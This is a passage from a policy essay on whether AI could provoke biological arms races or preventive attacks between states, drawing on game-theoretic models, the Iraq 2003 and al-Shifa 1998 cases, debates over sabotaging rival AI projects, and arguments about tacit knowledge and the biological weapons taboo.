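Debs and Monteiro also studied a longer version of the game, in which an attack prevents the target from arming for a limited number of periods. The longer the delay, the less suspicion the deterrer needs before it attacks, because the loss from attacking is spread over more periods of safety. More effective attacks are therefore more often mistaken. Suppose that a state would lose 20 a year if its rival had the weapons, and would also lose 20 by attacking. An attack that delays the rival by two years is worthwhile if the state thinks the chance that its rival is arming is above 50 per cent. If the attack delays the rival by ten years, the threshold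 falls to 10 per cent, and nine in ten attacks made at that threshold would be mistaken.

In principle, the deterrer could persuade the target not to arm by making concessions on whatever they dispute. In the longer game, such a bargain can fail to last even when both states are very patient. The deterrer prefers to fight if it would lose more each year through concessions than through a war, with the war's losses averaged over the years of safety it would bring.

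### Why delay and better monitoring can help a rival succeed

A state may know that a rival has a programme but be unsure how far it has advanced. Two other political scientists, Bas and Coe, modelled this situation in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, the rival has to complete two stages, each of which takes an unpredictable amount of time. The watching state sometimes receives a reliable report on which stage the rival has reached. In the main case, it attacks if it learns that the rival is in the second stage, while a report that the rival is still in the first eases its suspicion. When no report comes, its suspicion grows, and it may eventually attack without one. Bas and Coe prove that, without an agreement to stop, the rival always continues its programme.

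Suppose the rival has a one-in-five chance of completing each stage in any year. If it is still unarmed after one year without news, a watcher should put the probability that it has reached the second stage at 17 per cent. That probability rises to 38 per cent after three years and 50 per cent after five. If both chances fall to one in ten, perhaps because export controls have slowed the programme, the probability after five years is 33 per cent.

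That difference explains how slowing a rival's programme can backfire. Imagine a watcher that receives no news and attacks when its suspicion reaches 50 per cent. With the faster programme, it waits five years, and the rival has a 34 per cent chance of getting the weapon in that time. If the watcher also attacked the slower programme after five years, that chance would drop to 11 per cent. But the watcher's suspicion of the slower programme takes ten years to reach 50 per cent, and by then the rival's chance has risen to 30 per cent. The watcher may wait even longer, since a slower programme is less likely to finish in any one year. If it waits until its suspicion reaches 60 per cent, which takes fifteen years, the rival's chance rises to 49 per cent.

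Better monitoring can have the same effect. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that a state with good intelligence on a rival is more likely to learn that the rival's programme has made little progress. It may then become complacent and give the rival time to finish. This effect must have a limit, because a state that saw everything would always catch the rival in the last stage.

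Bas and Coe tested their theory on 219 cases from the history of nuclear weapons. Preventive attacks occurred in only about 6 per cent of cases when observers expected the programme to succeed within four years, and in 1.9 per cent when they expected it to take longer. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success seemed near. Reactors and enrichment plants let outsiders estimate how many years a nuclear programme still needs, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a biological weapon made with the help of AI.

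In this model, AI could raise suspicion without any report from inside the rival's laboratories. A government might have assumed the slower rate of progress and heard nothing for five years. If it then came to believe that AI had let the rival work at the faster rate from the beginning, its suspicion should rise from 33 to 50 per cent.

In an earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) showed that decisions about war depend on the shift in power that governments expect, which may differ from the one that occurs. A state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or do nothing about one that does. In their account, the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s partly because American officials expected the first Soviet bomb to come much later than 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one.

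### Iraq, 2003

Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. American officials had reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population. In 1995 it admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme that it had hidden from UN inspectors for four years. The inspectors left in 1998, and in October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The claim relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing it.

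In an essay on the war, Debs and Monteiro argue that Washington worried most about the prospect of an Iraqi nuclear weapon, because it would have protected Saddam Hussein from American force. After the easy victory of 1991, an invasion seemed a smaller burden than facing a nuclear-armed Iraq. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 then made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002, but their findings were ambiguous, and Washington wanted proof that Iraq had disarmed.

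Debs and Monteiro see the invasion as an application of the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. It holds that the government should treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as certain. This differs from the attack threshold, under which a government that weighs probabilities attacks on a 1 per cent suspicion only if the feared loss is more than a hundred times what it would lose by attacking. Under the doctrine, it attacks whenever the feared loss is the larger of the two. London's essay has no example of a government that became more precautionary as its uncertainty deepened. The United States after September 2001 may be one, although its caution led it to attack rather than to arm.

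After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and abandoned its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. The team found some old chemical munitions but no active programmes. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had maintained doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, his main regional enemy. Debs and Monteiro write that he may also have had Israel and opponents inside Iraq in mind. Baliga and Sjöström have modelled the advantages of such ambiguity, but in Iraq it helped cause the invasion that ended Saddam's rule.

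The political scientist David Lake disputes that rational calculation can explain the Iraq War. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* he accepts much of the strategic logic but says that both governments deceived themselves. Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, and Saddam Hussein never seriously assessed American resolve. Lake also objects that states always have imperfect information and can never fully bind themselves, so these problems cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq and spared North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro answer that the problems vary in severity. An attack on North Korea would have led to far heavier losses for the United States and its allies, because North Korea could have retaliated with conventional weapons. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because Washington had few military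 options there anyway.

Lake's further objection is harder to answer. Their model depends on the deterrer being uncertain, but he thinks everyone in the Bush administration, and nearly everyone else, was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. A government that is 90 per cent sure will attack even when a war costs most of what it would save. If Lake is right, the invasion was a mistake because the government's estimate of *p* was badly wrong, not because its threshold for attacking was low. Lake also thinks the government misjudged *C* by leaving out the cost of governing Iraq after Saddam Hussein was gone.

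This disagreement affects how AI might lead to mistaken attacks. If such attacks come from low thresholds for attacking, the danger lies in exaggerated fears of what a weapon could do. If they come from overconfident estimates, a government that admits its doubts may be less dangerous than one that mistakes a dual-use model for proof of a weapons programme.

William Spaniel, also a political scientist, argues that better information was available and that Washington ignored it. Once 100,000 American troops had gathered in Kuwait, Iraq began to cooperate, and the chief inspector, Hans Blix, later recalled that his Iraqi counterparts were "almost frantic" to supply documents and witnesses. If uncertainty had been Washington's problem, Spaniel says, it would have reopened negotiations at that point. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports at the time were much more ambiguous than his memoir.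 They add that even if Washington had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, it might still have gone to war because it doubted it could detect a later one.

If that is right, no inspection of existing sites could have prevented the war. The same problem would arise with a suspected AI capability. A country can open a laboratory to visitors and destroy a stockpile, but it cannot show that its scientists will never use AI to design a weapon.

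### The al-Shifa plant, 1998

The United States had acted on much thinner evidence five years earlier. On 20 August 1998 it fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, partly in retaliation for al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa. Officials justified the choice of target as preventive, saying the factory was involved in making chemical weapons and had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden.

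The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. American officials said it contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also cited suspected contacts between the plant's managers and Iraq's chemical weapons programme.

Later evidence soon undermined much of the public case. Officials had suggested that the factory made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine. They had not known that Salah Idris, a Saudi-based businessman, had bought it some months before the strike. A chemist hired by his lawyers found no trace of the suspect chemical in samples from the ruins. The United States froze Idris's American bank accounts, then released them in 1999 when he went to court. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request.

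President Bill Clinton and his senior advisers told the American commission on the September 2001 attacks that they still believed their judgement had been right. In its 2004 report, the commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. That doesn't prove the factory had no link to chemical weapons, since the missiles destroyed much of what investigators would have wanted to examine. But a single sample, whose handling outsiders could not check, was weak evidence for bombing a medicine factory.

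The al-Shifa case fits the attack threshold better than Iraq does. Firing a small number of cruise missiles put no American soldiers at risk, and Sudan had little ability to strike back. When *C* is that small, even a slight suspicion can seem enough to justify an attack. The United States also wanted to answer the embassy bombings, which lowered *C* further by making the strike easier to defend politically. Al-Shifa is therefore not a pure case of prevention, but it shows how a sign of dual use can become a reason to attack.

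### What could an attacker strike?

Al-Shifa and the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar were buildings at known locations, whereas a suspected capability that lies in a general-purpose AI model has no single location. The core of such a model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, which engineers can copy to other computers. Bombing the data centre where a company trained the model would not destroy copies elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the rival may be using a model released by a company in the attacker's own country.

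Data centres are also poor targets because the same machines may serve banks, hospitals and government offices, so an attack would do wide civilian damage and invite retaliation. The attacker would be starting a major war to remove a capability that the rival could restore from a backup.

A model cannot produce a weapon by itself. Somebody still has to make and test the agent, which requires laboratories, materials and trained people. An attacker could strike those, but would first have to find them among hundreds of sites that do legitimate medical research. Bombing a laboratory that held dangerous pathogens could also release them. These difficulties raise the threshold to 30 per cent or higher, and they may be the main reason to doubt that suspicion of AI-assisted weapons would often lead to air strikes.

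Bas and Coe's 2012 study supports the same conclusion. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. If both rivals can soon use similar AI models, neither gains a lasting lead from the models alone, so there is less reason for a preventive war. A government might still fear a lasting disadvantage if it believed its rival had combined AI with skills and facilities that the government could not match.

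None of this helps a weak country that a stronger one suspects. When *C* is low because the target cannot retaliate, as in Sudan, an attacker that cannot find the right laboratory may strike a plausible one instead.

### Proposals to sabotage AI projects

States might instead interfere with AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that major powers will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. They expect a state to sabotage such an attempt if it sees a rival making one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think it already describes the position of the leading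 AI states.

The measures they describe range from spying and covertly interfering with a model's training to open cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, physical strikes. To keep a confrontation under control, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities and be more open with one another about their projects. The threat of sabotage is meant to make a race for dominance pointless, so that no state has to carry out the threat.

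Under Debs and Monteiro's conditions, the threat prevents a dangerous project only if rivals are very likely to notice the project in time, and if sabotage would harm them less than the loss they fear. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, they argue, but governments cannot easily see how close a rival is to superintelligence, have not agreed which step would justify sabotage, and cannot be confident that it would set the rival back for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, also questioned whether attacks on AI infrastructure would work in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and warned that attempting them could lead to a wider conflict.

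Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They contend that deterrence does not need perfectly clear limits, since a state that is unsure when its rivals will act has reason to be careful. But uncertainty deters best when states know roughly what to avoid. Nuclear powers could recognise a missile launch, but an AI company that trains a larger model for commercial reasons may not know that a foreign government regards it as a threat.

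Sabotage is also dangerous because it has little downside for the attacker. A covert cyberattack kills few people, if any, and the attacker can deny it. If a state rates that downside at 2 and the loss it fears at 100, sabotage appears worthwhile at a suspicion of only 2 per cent, and at that threshold 98 per cent of attacks hit a project that was never a threat. The small downside also makes sabotage easy to repeat, so states could end up sabotaging one another's civilian research almost continuously. The victim may not know whether an intrusion is meant to slow a single AI project or to prepare for war, and could respond as if it were preparation for war.

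*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about the largest AI projects, which need so much electricity and so many specialised chips that they are hard to hide. A state that wanted AI for biological weapons would not need such a project. Biological design tools generally take far less computing power to train than the leading language models, and many are freely available. Sabotaging a rival's most advanced data centre would not affect those tools or the ordinary laboratories that a weapons programme would use.

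## The argument that usefulness, not technology, decides who arms

The fears behind arming and preventive attack both depend on the idea that AI could make biological weapons worth having. Cross and Carus doubt this. They argue that governments have mostly avoided these weapons because they are of little use, and that recent science has not changed that. They consider an arms race highly unlikely.

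This argument applies only to biological weapons. It would be harder to make for chemical weapons, which Syria used repeatedly even after joining the treaty against them.

### Why a biological arms race looks unlikely

The United States and the Soviet Union are the only countries known to have developed the means to spread biological agents over large areas. Even in the Soviet case, Cross and Carus find so little evidence of a military doctrine that they question whether the army had worked out how to use the weapons in battle. No country has ever ranked biological weapons as its most important military capability. Cross and Carus add that COVID-19 has probably made contagious agents even less attractive, because the pandemic was so unpredictable and did so much economic and political damage.

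A secret arsenal is also useless as a deterrent. To deter an attack, a state has to let its enemies know it has the weapon and would use it. A party to the BWC cannot say so without admitting it has broken the treaty. A state can hint at weapons without confirming them, as Saddam Hussein did towards Iran, but it risks the enemy misreading the hints.

Cross and Carus also think that states could not race because they could not compare their arsenals. In earlier arms races, such as the one between Britain and Germany over battleships before the First World War, each side could count the other's weapons. States rarely stockpile biological weapons. The larger programmes relied on factories that could produce agents and fill munitions when needed. A government that started its own programme would therefore not know whether it had caught up with its rival.

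States have raced on bad information before, which weakens this point. Cross and Carus list the Cold War "missile gap" among their examples of arms races. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The lead did not exist, but the United States expanded its own missile force anyway. A government that cannot measure a rival's arsenal might build too much instead of giving up. It might also want only enough weapons to retaliate, which does not require knowing how many the rival has.

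The behaviour of nuclear powers gives the argument better support. Britain, France and the United States abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. Nathan Paxton, who edited *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a statistical study by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, which found that countries seem much less likely to start seeking biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. But the Soviet Union kept both. Russia and North Korea, the only two countries that the U.S. State Department says have offensive biological programmes today, also have nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus can explain this by treating biological weapons as a possible complement to nuclear weapons, since the two have different effects, but that means accepting that some nuclear powers have seen a use for biological weapons.

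Cross and Carus's most direct evidence against an arms race is that no state threatened by a suspected programme has begun its own, despite years of accusations. Nobody can be sure of this because, as Cross and Carus themselves say, intelligence services are largely unable to detect covert biological programmes, especially small ones.

If three threatened states had secretly responded, and outsiders had an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering each programme, there would be a 34 per cent chance of missing all three. If the chance of discovery were 90 per cent, as it might be for a large arsenal with its own military units and exercises, the chance of missing all three would be one in a thousand. The lack of any known response is therefore good evidence that no state has built a large arsenal in response to a rival, but weak evidence that none has responded with a small laboratory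 programme.

### Technological determinism

Cross and Carus accuse many who worry about AI of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives the adoption of weapons regardless of politics, money, bureaucracy or society. On this view, if AI makes a new weapon possible, somebody will build it. They quote Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, who says that people who think this way often assume technological developments are "unstoppable" once they have begun.

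The history of biology since the 1970s fits poorly with the view that technology decides who arms. Scientists learned to read, copy and edit genes, and these skills spread around the world, yet the number of suspected weapons programmes fell. Cross and Carus conclude that having the capability is not leading states to seek the weapons. The decline has other possible causes, however. The Cold War ended, changes of regime helped to close the programmes in Rhodesia and South Africa, and a United Nations resolution led to the destruction of Iraq's biological weapons facilities by 1996. Better technology may have made the weapons somewhat more attractive, but political changes may have outweighed that effect.

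London argues that leaders may act on what they fear AI could do, not that AI will make states arm whatever their politics. The charge of determinism also misses this part of the argument about doubt, which concerns political judgement under uncertainty. Cross and Carus reply that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a security dilemma, and that fear of a rival's biological weapons does not by itself make it sensible to build a matching arsenal.

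Their own account of how programmes began is a bigger problem for their argument. In several countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States, influential scientists pressed governments to start work on biological weapons. They knew that biological agents could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas about their military use, and in some programmes people looked for a purpose only after work had started. If so, usefulness did not decide who began a programme, though it may better explain why most programmes stayed small and why governments closed them. An adviser with an impressive AI model could press a government in the same way today, and a defence ministry might pay for years of work before it learned that the weapon was of little use.

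### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Even a government that wants biological weapons may fail to make them. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that this expertise is a bigger barrier than equipment or materials. Living organisms are fragile and behave unpredictably, so scientists need years of practice to learn to handle them. American weapons scientists, many of them from leading universities, needed about two decades. Experienced virologists at one Soviet institute took five years to produce an existing weapon, even with on-site help from the people who had designed it.

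Organisation matters as much as skill in her account. Each stage of a weapon's development requires different specialists, who have to share what they learn and solve problems together. But a programme that must stay secret tends to split them into groups that know little about one another's work, so mistakes go unnoticed and knowledge stays with whoever acquired it. The BWC drives programmes into hiding, so it makes weapons harder to build even without inspectors.

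Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not expect AI to remove these barriers. New tools can automate some steps, but they bring new problems that take expertise to recognise and fix. A language model can pass on only what somebody has put into words, and scientists still have to test a design tool's output in a laboratory. Vogel takes a similar view in a more recent essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, describing AI-aided biological weapons as a concern but a distant possibility. She also warns that AI systems used to look for weapons programmes work with data that people can count or codify, so they may overlook the tacit side of weapons work, and that they are poor at inferring intent.

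*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) divides tacit knowledge into kinds that AI might affect differently. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as handling laboratory tools well, and an AI assistant may hardly change it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could explain if asked but haven't bothered to write down. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining the expertise of people in different fields. Sandbrink thinks that AI assistants could lower the barriers posed by weak and communal knowledge, and that laboratory robots might eventually reduce the need for manual skill.

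AI could do most to weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument where it depends on communal knowledge. If a few people with an AI system could do work that once took many specialists, a programme would lose less by keeping its staff apart. Sandbrink expects that AI able to do science with little supervision would help covert programmes for this reason.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge more broadly the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They identify the elements that make goal-directed technical projects succeed and argue that language models can describe them in words. They cite, among other evidence, a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. They also conversed with three AI models from 2024, found the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already help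 motivated users develop biological weapons.

However, their conversations tested only whether the guidance was accurate, not whether a project using it would succeed. They also did not test whether an organisation could produce a reliable weapon in quantity, which is where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley places some of the worst difficulties. The dispute matters less for rich states than for poor ones, because a rich state has always been able to acquire tacit knowledge by hiring specialists and waiting while they learn.

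Even if Brent and McKelvey are right that a weapon would be easier to make, it would be no more useful to an army than before. Lower costs could still tempt some governments, since a ministry may fund a cheap project with little chance of success when it would have refused an expensive one.

### Usefulness or taboo?

The specialists who doubt that technology drives arming disagree about what has held states back. Cross and Carus argue that the main reason is that the weapons are of little use. They think governments readily sign bans on weapons they do not want, especially if signing earns diplomatic credit. Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, attributes this restraint to a taboo instead.

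In her essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bentley describes a taboo as having three parts. People feel disgust, in this case at the deliberate spread of disease. They stigmatise the weapon, treating it as abnormal and condemning anyone who has it. They also "fetishize" it, singling it out as an exceptional danger. She recalls that James Leonard, an American ambassador to the United Nations, said the United States had negotiated the BWC to "get a norm on the books". Some analysts believe that biological weapons do offer a military advantage. Bentley argues that if they are right, or even if the question is open, something other than uselessness must explain why states hold back.

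Her conclusion does not quite follow, because the taboo is not the only remaining explanation for restraint. States may also hold back because the weapons are hard to make or because they fear retaliation. Cross and Carus object that the norm has arguably come under growing strain, yet they see no matching rise in the number of programmes. But the norm has weakened but not disappeared, and new programmes could be hidden. Cross and Carus also accept that the almost universal secrecy around these programmes shows that governments care about the norm.

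Nobody has the data to settle how useful biological weapons are. Paxton notes that some experts think they favour attackers, others think they favour defenders, and defence officials often say the weapons have no military use at all. He asks for fewer thought experiments and more evidence, including evidence about what governments with programmes believed at the time.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. Suppose a state arms if the weapon's usefulness to it, minus the practical drawbacks, is greater than what it would lose by breaking the norm. The figures below are invented.

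| | Usefulness | Loss from breaking the norm | If AI adds 8 to usefulness | If the norm loses all force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uselessness explains restraint | −2 | 4 | Arms (6 against 4) | Holds back (−2 against 0) |
| The taboo explains restraint | 10 | 20 | Holds back (18 against 20) | Arms (10 against 0) |

The state holds back today in both rows, so its restraint alone cannot show which explanation is correct. AI could change how useful the weapons are without changing how people feel about them. If Bentley is right, the taboo might keep states from arming despite that change. If Cross and Carus are right, the norm has rarely had to restrain a government that really wanted these weapons, and nobody knows how well it would restrain one.

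In practice the two causes are hard to separate. The norm makes the weapons less useful by forcing programmes into secrecy, where they work badly. A more useful weapon might in turn weaken the taboo. The disgust Bentley describes comes partly from how disease spreads and kills indiscriminately. Some officials might find an agent less repellent if it did not spread and its makers presented it as precise, although its victims would still have been deliberately poisoned or infected.

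Bentley wants governments to strengthen the taboo for its own sake, through official statements, education and new agreements. Bentley offers the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a model, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Stigma may have more effect on biological weapons, which almost every state has already renounced.

### Could AI make biological weapons more useful?

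Sandbrink accepts that usefulness matters to states and argues that AI could make biological weapons more useful. He explains that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its weapons, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation. Biological weapons might appeal more to states if biological design tools made agents more predictable and easier to direct at particular places or populations.

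The most serious challenge to Cross and Carus is that their conclusion can be disputed using their own standard of usefulness. Past weapons were of little use for particular reasons, and some of those could change. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet Union spent the last 20 years of its programme trying and failing to develop new engineered pathogens. Design tools might help most with that kind of problem.

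Sandbrink himself called the risks largely speculative, and the tools he examined in 2023 could design only proteins with relatively simple functions. Better design would also leave some obstacles in place. A more predictable agent would reduce the fear of retaliation only if the victim could not tell who had attacked.

A commander would not stake a campaign on a computer's prediction either. Somebody would have to test the weapon in the physical world, and Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge researcher who calls the transition from digital to physical "a significant pinch point". Large trials are also among the activities that intelligence services have the best chance of noticing. A state might therefore have to choose between testing a weapon enough to trust it and keeping the programme secret.

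Whether a state arms also depends on what the weapon would be useful for. The improvements Sandbrink describes would help an attacker but would not protect a country against a disease someone else released. A state with aggressive plans might want such a weapon, but its frightened neighbour would gain little from copying it. The neighbour might do better to invest in vaccines and hospitals or seek a nuclear-armed ally, though it might also consider a preventive attack.

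RAND's announcement (2026) of a report on defences against AI-enabled biological attacks quotes the lead author, Steph Guerra, as saying that AI is lowering "motivational" barriers as well as technical and operational ones. If this were true of states, it would directly contradict Cross and Carus. But Guerra was describing the barriers that have stopped "most actors", a group that includes lone individuals, and the announcement gives no example of a government whose motives have changed. It says that state programmes are harder to disrupt than individuals and may respond better to higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. This assumes that states still weigh costs against benefits, much as Cross and Carus suppose. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra added that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

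AI could affect motives by changing what people believe. Sandbrink points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem achievable, more people may attempt it. Something similar could happen in governments, because leaders decide whether to pursue a weapon based on how useful they think it would be. Cross and Carus's argument depends on a shared belief that biological weapons are not worth the trouble, and doubt about what AI makes possible could weaken that belief before anyone has built a better weapon.

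Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries about the same problem for a different reason. She says officials and experts have for decades described biological weapons as easy to make, which exaggerates the threat and may make the weapons more appealing. She recommends that governments dissuade potential users by publicising how hard and uncertain the work is. Such a policy would be only as credible as the evidence about current AI models, and a government that played down a real advance would lose credibility. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) draws on five expert workshops and finds that AI complicates familiar ideas about arms races and the balance between attack and defence. Its proposed research agenda suggests that much is still unknown.

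### Assassination and sabotage

Cross and Carus claim that biological weapons are of little use, except for killing individual opponents. Some governments value them for this because the death may look natural and the killers can deny involvement. Most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services and have concentrated on assassination. The known cases have all involved toxins, not contagious disease. States could also use biological agents covertly against crops, livestock or infrastructure to weaken an enemy without open war.

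Assassinations by poison are weak evidence of whether biological weapons would help an army. An assassin needs only a small amount of poison and no military doctrine. Other states have no reason to match the capability, because owning a poison does not protect anyone from being poisoned. As far as Cross and Carus can tell, Russian poisonings have not led other countries to adopt the same methods. A count of state programmes that included assassination units alongside battlefield arsenals would therefore overstate the danger of an arms race.

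AI might matter sooner for covert killing than for war. Security services already want biological and chemical weapons for this purpose, so the demand does not depend on AI, and they do not need the large-scale production that so many military programmes failed to achieve. But a laboratory that makes poisons for a security service breaks the BWC, and from outside it may look much like the beginning of a larger programme. A rival that discovered it would have evidence of a violation but no reliable way to tell how large the programme was meant to become.

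## The argument that ambiguity can discourage arming

A government that cannot tell how far a rival's weapons programme has gone may decide that attacking the rival is too risky. The rival is then safer without having built any weapons, so it has less reason to build them. If so, doubt about whether states have adopted such weapons could help keep those states unarmed.

Theorists call this protection deterrence by doubt, a phrase that *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) attributes to an Iraqi general describing Saddam Hussein's policy. States that do have weapons can use ambiguity too. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, which may give it a deterrent without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

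### Doves, opportunists and hawks

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models the idea with two states. A strong state, which already has advanced weapons, faces a weak state that has none. The weak state secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the strong state decides whether to attack.

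Only the strong state knows how much it would gain from an attack, and only the weak state knows whether it is an ordinary government or what Baliga and Sjöström call a "crazy" one, which might share its weapons with terrorists. "Reckless" is a better word, since even that government calculates its interests.

The table shows the strong state's payoff first in each cell.

| | Weak state armed | Weak state unarmed |
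|---|---|---|
| Strong state attacks | *a* − *c*, *g* − *h* | *a*, −*h* |
| Strong state does not attack | −*d*, *v* | 0, 0 |

An attack brings the strong state a gain *a*, which is negative if it dislikes war, and inflicts a loss *h* on the weak state. A weapon lets the weak state recover *g* of that loss and inflicts an extra loss *c* on the strong state. If the strong state leaves an armed weak state alone, it suffers harm *d*, which is larger if the weak state is reckless. A reckless weak state also gains *v* from keeping a weapon in peacetime, but *v* is zero for an ordinary one. The weak state also bears separate losses from its programme and from any inspection.

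Let *D* be the average value of *d*, given the strong state's initial estimate of how likely its rival is to be reckless. The strong state is one of three types:

- A dove has *a* < 0 and would not attack even an unarmed state.
- An opportunist has 0 < *a* < *c* − *D* and attacks only if it believes its rival is unarmed.
- A hawk has *a* > *c* − *D* and attacks either way.

Baliga and Sjöström also assume that *c* is larger than *D* but smaller than the harm expected from a reckless state. A weapon therefore deters an opportunist that knows nothing about the weapon's owner, but makes an attack more attractive to an opportunist that is sure the owner is reckless. This gives an armed state a reason not to reveal its weapon, because if it did so when other states did not, the strong state might conclude that it was reckless.

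### Why a hidden weapon is worth less

Suppose that *h* is 11, *g* is 10 and *c* is 8, and that one weak state in ten is reckless. If the strong state leaves an armed rival alone, it loses 2 if the rival is ordinary and 12 if the rival is reckless, so *D* is 3. A reckless state's *v* is 0.5. A programme costs 2.65 and succeeds half the time, and the weak state loses 0.1 from an inspection. If *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −4 and 6, the strong state has a 40 per cent chance of being a dove, 50 per cent of being an opportunist and 10 per cent of being a hawk. These invented figures satisfy the conditions under which Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of strong state prefers concealment.

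If inspections reveal everything, both opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed state, so it has a 60 per cent chance of losing 11. Only hawks attack an armed state, and it loses 1 when they do. After the cost of inspection, having a weapon is worth 6.4 on average. A programme with an even chance of success is therefore worth 3.2, which is more than its cost, so the weak state arms.

A weapon that nobody can see doesn't prevent an attack. To an ordinary state, it is worth 10 if an attack comes and nothing otherwise. A programme therefore has an expected value of five times the probability of attack, and is worthwhile only if that probability is above 53 per cent.

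Ordinary states have to arm sometimes for the doubt to last. If they never did, only reckless states would have weapons, so the strong state would face a 5 per cent chance of meeting an armed opponent. It would then attack 62 per cent of the time, which would make arming worthwhile for ordinary states. If ordinary states always armed, the strong state would attack only 35 per cent of the time, and arming would not be worthwhile. In equilibrium, an ordinary state starts a programme a third of the time.

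This can work even if governments do not choose at random. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the strong state may not know how much a programme would cost its rival. The rival would arm if the cost were low and hold back if it were high, but outsiders could not tell the two cases apart.

| | Inspections reveal everything | Weapons stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weak state is armed | 50% | 20% |
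| Chance of an attack | 35% | 53% |
| Chance of an attack on an armed state | 5% | 11% |

In this example, concealment makes arming much less likely but attacks more common. When the strong state cannot see whether the other state is armed, an unarmed state's chance of being attacked falls slightly, from 60 to 53 per cent, while an armed state's chance rises from 10 to 53 per cent.

Baliga and Sjöström judge concealment by what each government prefers, and they count an attacker's gains as benefits. Someone mainly concerned with preventing war, or the use of biological weapons in war, could look at the same figures and prefer inspections.

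### When concealment stops helping

The benefit depends on how much a programme costs. With the other figures unchanged, an ordinary state arms for certain if the cost is below 1.75, whether or not it can hide, so concealment only deprives opportunists of information. Between 1.75 and 2.5, concealment reduces arming, but some opportunists still prefer inspections. Every type of strong state benefits from concealment only if the cost is between 2.5 and 2.8.

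When the cost of arming is 2.8 or more, an ordinary state would not arm in full view if the strong state took a visible weapon as a sign of recklessness. Baliga and Sjöström accept the conventional case for inspections at these costs, because the strong state gains nothing from ambiguity if a state would not arm in full view.

In another version of the model, opportunists disagree about inspections, and what the strong state says can matter. Some opportunists demand inspections because they want to know whether an attack is safe. Doves and hawks both sound conciliatory because they have already decided what to do and would rather the weak state stayed unarmed. If hawks are too common relative to doves, the weak state stops believing conciliatory statements and this pattern no longer holds.

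### Secrecy compared with inspection

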